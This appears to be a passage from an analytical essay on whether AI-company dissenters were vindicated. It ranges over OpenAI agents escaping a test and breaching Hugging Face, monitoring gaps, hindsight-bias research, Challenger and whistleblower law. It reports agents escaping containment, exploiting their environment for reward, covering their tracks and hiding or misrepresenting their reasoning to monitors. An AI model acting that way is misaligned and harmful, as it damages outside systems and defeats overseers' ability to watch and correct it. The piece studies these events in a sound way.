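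Coxon's request for a slowdown is definite, but no particular accident would prove it right. Axios wrote that such vague warnings are impossible to validate, and that critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their value. Its journalists, who had been talking to dozens of insiders for months, still thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models.

### The emails before the attack on Hugging Face

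The emails that the two OpenAI employees sent executives about monitoring are much better evidence for the view, because they came before the attack and the executives answered them. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman broke the story on 29 September 2026 in the New York Times article that DT Next carried.

The executives put the release schedule first, and the employees say the company added no security protocols. The employees also told the reporters that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

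Meanwhile, there were also warning signs in the models' behaviour. On 27 June, according to Sabin, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the test.

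The emails easily pass three of the six questions, those on timing, audience and refusal. The Times says Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. It doesn't identify the executives who answered the emails.

It is less clear that the emails named the failure, because the Times article doesn't mention any prediction that a model would escape, let alone attack another company. A missing smoke alarm doesn't start a fire, but someone who had complained about it would have good reason to feel vindicated if the house burned down while everyone was asleep.

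On the fifth question, whether the named failure occurred, the lack of monitoring turned out to be real and harmful, but it was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools weren't working, and that some of them were rewarded for it. This kind of training could have made an escape more likely however closely people were watching.

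On 29 October, a month after the Times article, OpenAI acknowledged that the incident had begun in internal cybersecurity tests where it was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. This supported the most important part of the employees' complaint, that monitoring during tests was inadequate. It is not known whether the emails were about these tests.

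OpenAI also published some evidence on the sixth question, whether the change would have helped. When it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached any outside service. When another agent escaped in September, a person began reviewing the case three minutes after the monitors flagged it. Staff who reacted as quickly in July would have had more than a day to stop the agents before the breach.

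This result calls for caution because no independent group has published a check of it. OpenAI had also greatly expanded its monitoring after the attack and then tested it on that same attack, so the replay can't show what the monitors available in the spring would have caught. The June alert is a bigger reason for caution, because a monitoring tool worked and the people who reviewed its findings let the test continue. Staff might have responded to more alerts in the same way. Adding monitors when the two employees complained would probably have helped, but only if the staff on call had also become more willing to stop a test.

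The Times reporters saw the emails but did not publish them, and the employees are unnamed because they had no permission to speak. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses. That is no reason to think the emails are false, but the full text could change the verdict. The answer to the third question would be a clear yes if the employees wrote that an unwatched agent might break out and attack someone, and closer to no if they only asked for better monitoring in general.

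OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the published remarks, he did not dispute the email exchange or explain the executives' answer.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Constantin reports that the Democrats also complained about an earlier reply, which OpenAI had sent to one of them, Greg Casar, on 31 August. That reply discussed the attack but did not mention the employees' warnings. The Democrats' letter relies on the Times for what the emails contained, so it doesn't corroborate the story.

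Legal action may eventually make the emails public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other companies over the risk that people will lose control of AI. Marcus summed up the affair as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos". He expects the warning to be the first exhibit if anyone sues over the harm the agents did.

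Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Someone who holds this view would say that all four companies are under the same pressure to hurry. But no one has reported a similar exchange of emails at the other three. If their models escaped without anybody overruling a warning, OpenAI's might have escaped even if its executives had listened. This is another reason to treat the emails as stronger evidence that OpenAI refused a sensible precaution than that the refusal caused a disaster.

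### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

The sources gave two technical reasons. First, the companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safety controls. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them.

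Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about keeping the best models for internal use. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

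Nobody knows yet whether these warnings will prove right. No one has clearly overruled them either, because the companies were still debating whether to release the models. But the technical worries are specific enough to check later. If a company releases one of these models over its staff's objections, and the model then gets around its controls while writing harmless-looking reasoning for its monitors, the employees will have a strong case that they were right. They will look too pessimistic if the model behaves well for years.

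If the companies never release the models, the prediction about release will go untested, but the danger may remain. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

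## The view that vindication is mostly hindsight

A sceptic would point out that people who read about the two OpenAI employees' emails know that the company's models later attacked Hugging Face. The executives answered the emails without knowing that, and probably while dealing with many other messages about things that might go wrong.

A head of product might have thirty emailed objections to deal with a month before a launch. A tester wants to check how the model handles medical questions, an engineer wants to rebuild the logging system, and a lawyer is worried about elections. If each request would take the same team a week, granting them all would delay the launch by about seven months. She grants ten and refuses twenty. Then something goes wrong that one of the refused emails had described, and reporters find that email but nobody asks to see the other nineteen.

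The manager may have chosen badly, but she could also have chosen well and ended up in the same position, because someone who turns down twenty reasonable requests will sometimes see one of the feared events happen. The dissenter would then have been right about the danger, though the manager may still have been right to refuse, given what she knew. Psychologists have found that people struggle to separate these two judgements.

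### How knowing the outcome changes the odds

The classic experiments on hindsight bias appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the chance of each outcome without knowing what had happened. For each of four other groups, he added a sentence to the passage that presented a different outcome as the true one.

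Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average. Students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Students who believed a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, against 21.3% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

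Knowing an outcome made it seem more likely, and the proportional increase was largest for unlikely outcomes. For example, students who didn't know how a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta ended rated the actual outcome 11.2% likely, while those who knew rated it 30.6% likely.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage on Nepal mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 4.28 when they didn't know who had won, 5.78 when they believed the British had, and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. An old email about monitoring may likewise seem much more important after a breakout than it did before.

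Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points likelier than the uninformed group had. Another group had to guess how students who hadn't known the outcome had rated it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Judging what OpenAI's executives should have foreseen is much the same task.

People are sometimes right to raise an estimate after an event. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, without knowing how many are red and how many are blue. After two reds and two blues, the chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50%. If it is blue, the estimate should go up a little, to about 57% if every mixture was equally likely at the start. An AI model's escape should likewise raise people's estimates of how likely escapes are. But Fischhoff and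 Beyth suspected that in real life such increases often reflect little more than a "knew it all along" attitude.

Someone who avoids hindsight bias can still fall into outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. To separate the two biases, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students the odds in 15 medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

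Twenty students is a tiny sample, and because each saw both versions of a case, many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran the heart case again with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings of the decision after success and after failure was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64.

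The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 people, succeeded and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the successful team also repeated a related experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

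Two reviews of the wider research suggest that hindsight bias has a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. It estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision in some circumstances and, at most, the decisions of 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task. A bias of that size could easily change the judgment in a close case, but it is too small to account for every dissenter who seems to have been right.

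### The same warning before and after a flood

The experiment most like an overruled warning comes from Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), in which 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when the river is usually frozen and no boats pass. If ice or debris jams under the bridge, an operator can raise it and prevent a flood.

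The students had to apply Judge Learned Hand's rule for negligence, which American courts use. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. A second group heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without one. A barge and some ice had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told this group to use only the information available when the city made its decision. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge added that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could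 have gone.

| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

All three groups also saw a memo in which a civil engineer from the city's own disaster commission explained how ice or debris could cause a flood and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman then attacked him as "overzealous". The students heard that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector vaguely remembered four or five cases in 40 years.

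The engineer was a dissenting insider who had put his case in a memo at the time. About three quarters of the people who heard that case before the flood rejected it, but after the flood a majority thought the city had been negligent to reject it. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, because the flood was the only new information and the memo had been available from the start.

If the true chance of a flood was 5% a year, the city was right to refuse, and it saved $50,000 a year on average. But over ten winters it had a 40% chance of at least one flood, so it could make the correct decision every year and still have to explain the engineer's memo to a jury.

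But the experiment doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly, because the case was invented and had no true probability. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the people who judged in advance may have been wrong, perhaps because they underestimate whatever hasn't happened yet. If so, knowing about the flood made the other group's judgment more accurate. This matters for AI companies, whose managers often have to judge the risk of failures that have never happened.

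The study has other limits. The students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and a trial, unlike a planning hearing, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Still, disputes about AI companies also tend to start with an accident and a search for someone to blame. On the day the Times published its story, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's management should be replaced. He compared the affair to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fires after rear-end collisions, and predicted high punitive damages. He may be right, but he already knew the outcome when he made these judgments.

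### The companies' defence

In the Times report that DT Next carried, OpenAI pointed to its internal channels and said it took immediate action on flaws that independent security researchers had found. But the researchers said the company had at first disregarded them.

Disagreement inside a company is normal, and it would be more worrying if nobody objected to anything at a company building powerful AI. So overruled objections prove very little. Having a channel for objections also proves little, because staff can use it and still get a poor answer. The executives' reported answer to the two employees was about the release schedule. The executives would have a stronger defence if they had written that the extra monitoring would catch almost nothing, or that other precautions were more urgent.

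A company can also argue that testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will do, so a company that releases a model gradually and is ready to withdraw it may learn faster than one that keeps testing. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025, although some testers had already sensed that something was off. This argument works when the first failures are small and reversible. It doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was internal and users had no chance to discover the fault.

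A more serious argument is that delay does harm. If a new model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients lose out every month it stays in testing. Under Judge Hand's rule, that harm counts against the precaution, so a manager can believe a warning, refuse the precaution and be right. But harm to strangers also counts in full, and some of the company's losses count for less than they seem to the company. OpenAI's loss of a customer to a rival, for example, is hardly a loss to the public.

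Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for the emails, because the company has not published how long the extra monitoring would have taken or what risk the executives thought they were taking. OpenAI's later decision to slow some development suggests that it now thinks some delay is justified. A sceptic could fairly reply that it reached this conclusion after the attack, with the same hindsight as everyone else.

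### Alarms as advertising

Separately, some critics argue that frightening warnings help sell AI. If a company's own staff say its product might escape human control, an investor may conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, come close to making this charge. They argue that sensational claims about what AI can do have brought attention, political power and venture capital to influential figures, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They ask whether the feared catastrophes are plausible or what another scholar calls "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". In their view, speculation about such catastrophes makes it harder to regulate the harm that AI is already doing.

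Their complaint is about famous people with companies, institutions or fortunes to promote. It applies less well to ordinary employees, although those who own shares could gain if alarm raised the company's value. The dissenters' conduct is their best answer. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote it. The two OpenAI employees first complained in private emails, which gave the company no publicity.

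A company might still benefit from a sincere warning, depending on what the warning implies about the company. A prediction that a model will soon be too clever for anyone to control is somewhat flattering, while a complaint that nobody is properly monitoring the tests makes the company look careless. Marcus accepts the second kind of warning but not the first. He treats the employees' warning as damning, yet he writes of "so-called rogue agents" because he thinks the agents do what they are programmed to do.

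A self-serving warning can be true. A company that profits from its model's reputation for being dangerous may also have a dangerous model, and outsiders need evidence about the model to know whether it is.

### What a dated email can settle

A dated record almost completely answers one of the sceptic's complaints, that people misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The two employees might misremember how worried they were, but their emails still show what they wrote at the time.

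The emails don't show how much they stood out at the time. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that before an event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his work, he credits her with explaining how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were "buried in noise". The signals were real, but they were much easier to find after the attack than before it.

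Hindsight can also make an organisation overconfident. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on his original paper, Fischhoff warns that people who find the past unsurprising may face many surprises in the future. If OpenAI's managers decide that the emails made the attack obvious, they may expect the next important warning to look obvious too.

To find out how much the emails stood out, an investigator would need the other messages that reached the same executives in the same months. The refusal would look more forgivable if there were fifty equally urgent messages than if there were three. OpenAI has not published them. Employees described months of complaints about testing to the Times, and these would be harder to dismiss as noise than a single email. But the reporters published those recollections after the attack, when everyone knew which complaints had mattered.

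Asking people who don't know the outcome would help. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors judge the precaution before they hear about the accident. They doubt it would work perfectly, because jurors would infer from the trial itself that something went wrong. An investigator could do something similar with a company's files by removing names, mixing the disputed email with others from the same period, and asking outside engineers which ones they would have acted on. Engineers who recognised the case could at least write down why the test might have ended harmlessly. This kind of exercise reduced hindsight bias in earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, but merely asking people to imagine other outcomes did not reduce it in their own experiment.

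Until somebody does this, the outcome is legitimate but weak evidence. Baron and Hershey say that a bad result adds nothing when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, as their students did about the heart patient. When outsiders know very little, they can reasonably suspect that a disaster came from a bad decision, particularly if the decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. Outsiders judging an AI company with confidential files are much closer to the second situation. A company that thinks the public is judging it unfairly in hindsight could therefore improve its case by releasing the records.

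We can also learn more from outcomes that repeat. The Times counted about a dozen incidents of worrying behaviour by OpenAI's systems, including attempts to breach other organisations. One escape might be bad luck, but after several, a manager can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. This counts against the executives only if they knew of earlier incidents when they answered the emails. The Times dates the emails only to "months before" the July attack, so the executives may well have refused before staff saw agents going online without permission around the end of May.

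## The view that procedures matter more than the individual dissenter

People who argue about what OpenAI's executives should have foreseen treat the refusal as a single decision by a few people. Someone who thinks procedures matter more would ask why the safety of the tests depended on that decision. If OpenAI had enforced a firm rule that no test could start with the monitors off, there would have been less for the two employees to complain about and for the executives to refuse.

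On this view, most warnings fail because of how organisations handle them: who has to prove what, who hears about a disagreement, whether an objector must get an answer, and what happens to people who object. A braver engineer or a kinder manager would change little. Its supporters often cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although it is better known as a story of heroes and villains.

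### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the metal and opened a small gap in the joint. The rubber had to spring back quickly to keep the gap sealed, but rubber stiffens in the cold and springs back more slowly.

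Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had been worried for a year. After a cold launch in January 1985, he found soot between the two sealing rings of a joint, which meant gas had got past the first. That June, engineers found worse damage in a nozzle joint from another flight. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eaten into the second.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. Failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. He wanted Thiokol to give an official team the authority to work on the problem full time. He did not mention cold weather or ask for flights to stop.

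Thiokol did set up a team in August, so nobody flatly overruled the memo. But the team was small and struggled to get what it needed. In October Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. Thiokol's engineers had a few hours to prepare charts for a teleconference with NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

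NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, didn't think the data showed that cold was to blame. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. When someone asked Boisjoly to put a number on the danger, he could only say that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

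Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. When they came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody in Utah spoke up. In Florida, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative there, kept objecting and refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch knew nothing about the argument.

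The engineers had better evidence than they managed to show. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. The pattern is much harder to see when looking only at the flights with damage, as people did before the launch. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the pre-launch data to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. They knew the outcome when they chose what to analyse, so hindsight may have helped them. Still, a routine that made engineers plot every flight might have done more to protect the crew than a more eloquent argument from Boisjoly.

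### Normalisation of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". In this simpler account, the engineers knew the danger and their managers overrode them for commercial reasons.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

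The fault first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas wore away about 0.05 inches of an O-ring. The design had not allowed for any erosion, but engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable. When erosion reappeared in 1984, tests showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so they treated some erosion as an acceptable risk. Later they also accepted some gas getting past the first ring because they expected the second to hold. After the nozzle damage in 1985, Marshall formally barred further launches until the problem was fixed, then waived the restriction before every flight.

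Each of these steps had an analysis and a signature, and Thiokol's own engineers wrote many of the analyses. Every shuttle that came home seemed to confirm their conclusions. By January 1986, anyone who called the joint too dangerous to fly was contradicting years of approved paperwork.

Vaughan explains the teleconference in the same way. In NASA's engineering culture, people were expected to support their claims with numbers, and Boisjoly had a well-informed hunch. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. On this account, the managers at Thiokol and NASA could all believe they were being rigorous, and the decision didn't require anyone to be callous about the crew.

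Vaughan's argument is persuasive about the years before the launch, but less so about the half-hour in which managers overruled the engineers. No NASA procedure required Mason to tell Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, or required four managers to settle an engineering question without the engineers. McDonald worked in the same culture and refused to sign the launch recommendation. His memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), blames individual managers far more than Vaughan does.

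The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003 is better evidence for Vaughan's view. Foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Seventeen years after Challenger, most of the senior people had been replaced, yet the board that investigated Columbia found much the same pattern and drew on her work to explain it.

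But Columbia is also evidence against relying on better written procedures alone. NASA had adopted several after Challenger, including a new safety office and a confidential reporting system, and they didn't save Columbia's crew of seven. The view is easier to defend if "procedures" means what people in an organisation do when somebody objects, whatever the manual says.

### Why employees stay silent

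Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that the silence of the engineers in Utah at the end was normal, and not a sign that they lacked courage. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, mostly from professional firms, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was a fear of seeming negative or troublesome. About a quarter said that speaking up would have been pointless, slightly more than said they feared punishment.

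The study was small and relied on people's memories, but it suggests why a law against retaliation may not be enough. Such a law might reassure someone who expects to lose her job, but it doesn't help someone who expects her boss to ignore her warning. An organisation can address that second worry by promising a reasoned answer, as the US nuclear regulator does in its formal programme for staff who disagree with a decision.

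Managers can also mistake silence for safety. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors on hospital wards and expected the best-led teams to report the fewest. They reported more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. If a head of product receives no objections in the month before a launch, the product may be good, or staff may be afraid to object.

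In later work with James Detert, Edmondson found that employees follow unwritten rules such as never embarrassing the boss in front of the boss's superiors. People often bring these rules from earlier jobs, so they may keep quiet even with a manager who wants to hear bad news. This helps explain the end of the teleconference, when an engineer who disagreed would have had to contradict his vice-president in front of the company's biggest customer.

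### David Robinson's case for borrowing from nuclear power

David Robinson wrote or oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 of its main launches. He also led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for identifying and measuring the risks of its most advanced models, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he then quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants.

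Robinson's complaint is about how OpenAI works in general. According to the summary of the essay in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. Robinson thinks this guarantees failures. He mentions the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. He accepts that trial and error has helped OpenAI grow quickly, but says the errors become more damaging as the models become more capable.

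Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, which use redundancy and long planning so that a single mistake doesn't become a disaster. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both will fail together only once in 10,000. But if one cause can disable both, they may fail together almost once in 100. With Challenger's O-rings, the bending that opened a gap at the first ring could also keep the second from sealing. NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in 1982 for this reason, but some engineers and managers continued to treat it as one.

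AI agents may make real redundancy even harder to achieve because, unlike a valve in a power station, they may try to get round the alarm. On 1 October 2026 the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. If an agent that escapes also hides its escape, containment and monitoring will tend to fail together. Robinson also calls for a new science of controlling autonomous agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, so he seems to recognise that existing engineering won't be enough.

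The comparison has other weak points. Nuclear engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways a new model might misbehave. Tom's Hardware points out that aviation and nuclear power also learned many of their lessons from disasters, so they were once as reactive as Robinson says OpenAI is. A nuclear plant also needs a licence, which a regulator can refuse. Robinson concentrated on culture and said new rules and laws would not be enough.

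David Robinson, who drafted OpenAI's main safety procedure, thinks such procedures are not enough, which is a serious objection to the simplest form of this view. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. In September he had posted that things at OpenAI were changing by the day, but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. He also acknowledges that he is still working out how to put his proposal into practice.

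### What discourages dissent at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked other departing employees to make the promise that Kokotajlo refused to make. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the clause that put their earned shares at risk, and reported that the agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

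The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with as much to lose as Kokotajlo has good reason not to test whether the company means it. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up their right to government rewards for reporting wrongdoing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI smarter than themselves. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. At the time it was unclear what they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

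Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its main secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when the company later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he wasn't just given another warning. The alleged leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

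OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. It has not published the memo, so outsiders can't tell how specific it was or what requests it contained. An employee can raise a sound concern and also break a rule about confidential documents, and a company can have mixed motives for dismissing him.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 looks very similar. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager told him he had lost the company's trust because of how he communicated with METR. He was given no details and nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor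 its agents' reasoning. The researchers' letter, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with other organisations.

OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

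Someone who thinks procedures matter most doesn't need to know which side is right. The researchers' former colleagues can't tell what the researchers did wrong, so their safest course is to talk to outside assessors as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may tell an assessor, with written reasons when the company finds that someone has broken it, would protect the company's secrets and let other staff keep talking to assessors.

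### What the law protects in December 2026

Two laws now give some AI workers specific protection, and a third is still before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower law | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
| **Who is covered** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Current and former employees, and contractors |
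| **For what** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
| **Who may receive a report** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
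| **What follows** | Large developers must investigate and send the reporter monthly updates | The recipient must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months | A worker who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 goes furthest in regulating how a company handles a report. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous reporting channel, and its directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. The law also requires these developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of a framework is now reporting a breach of the law.

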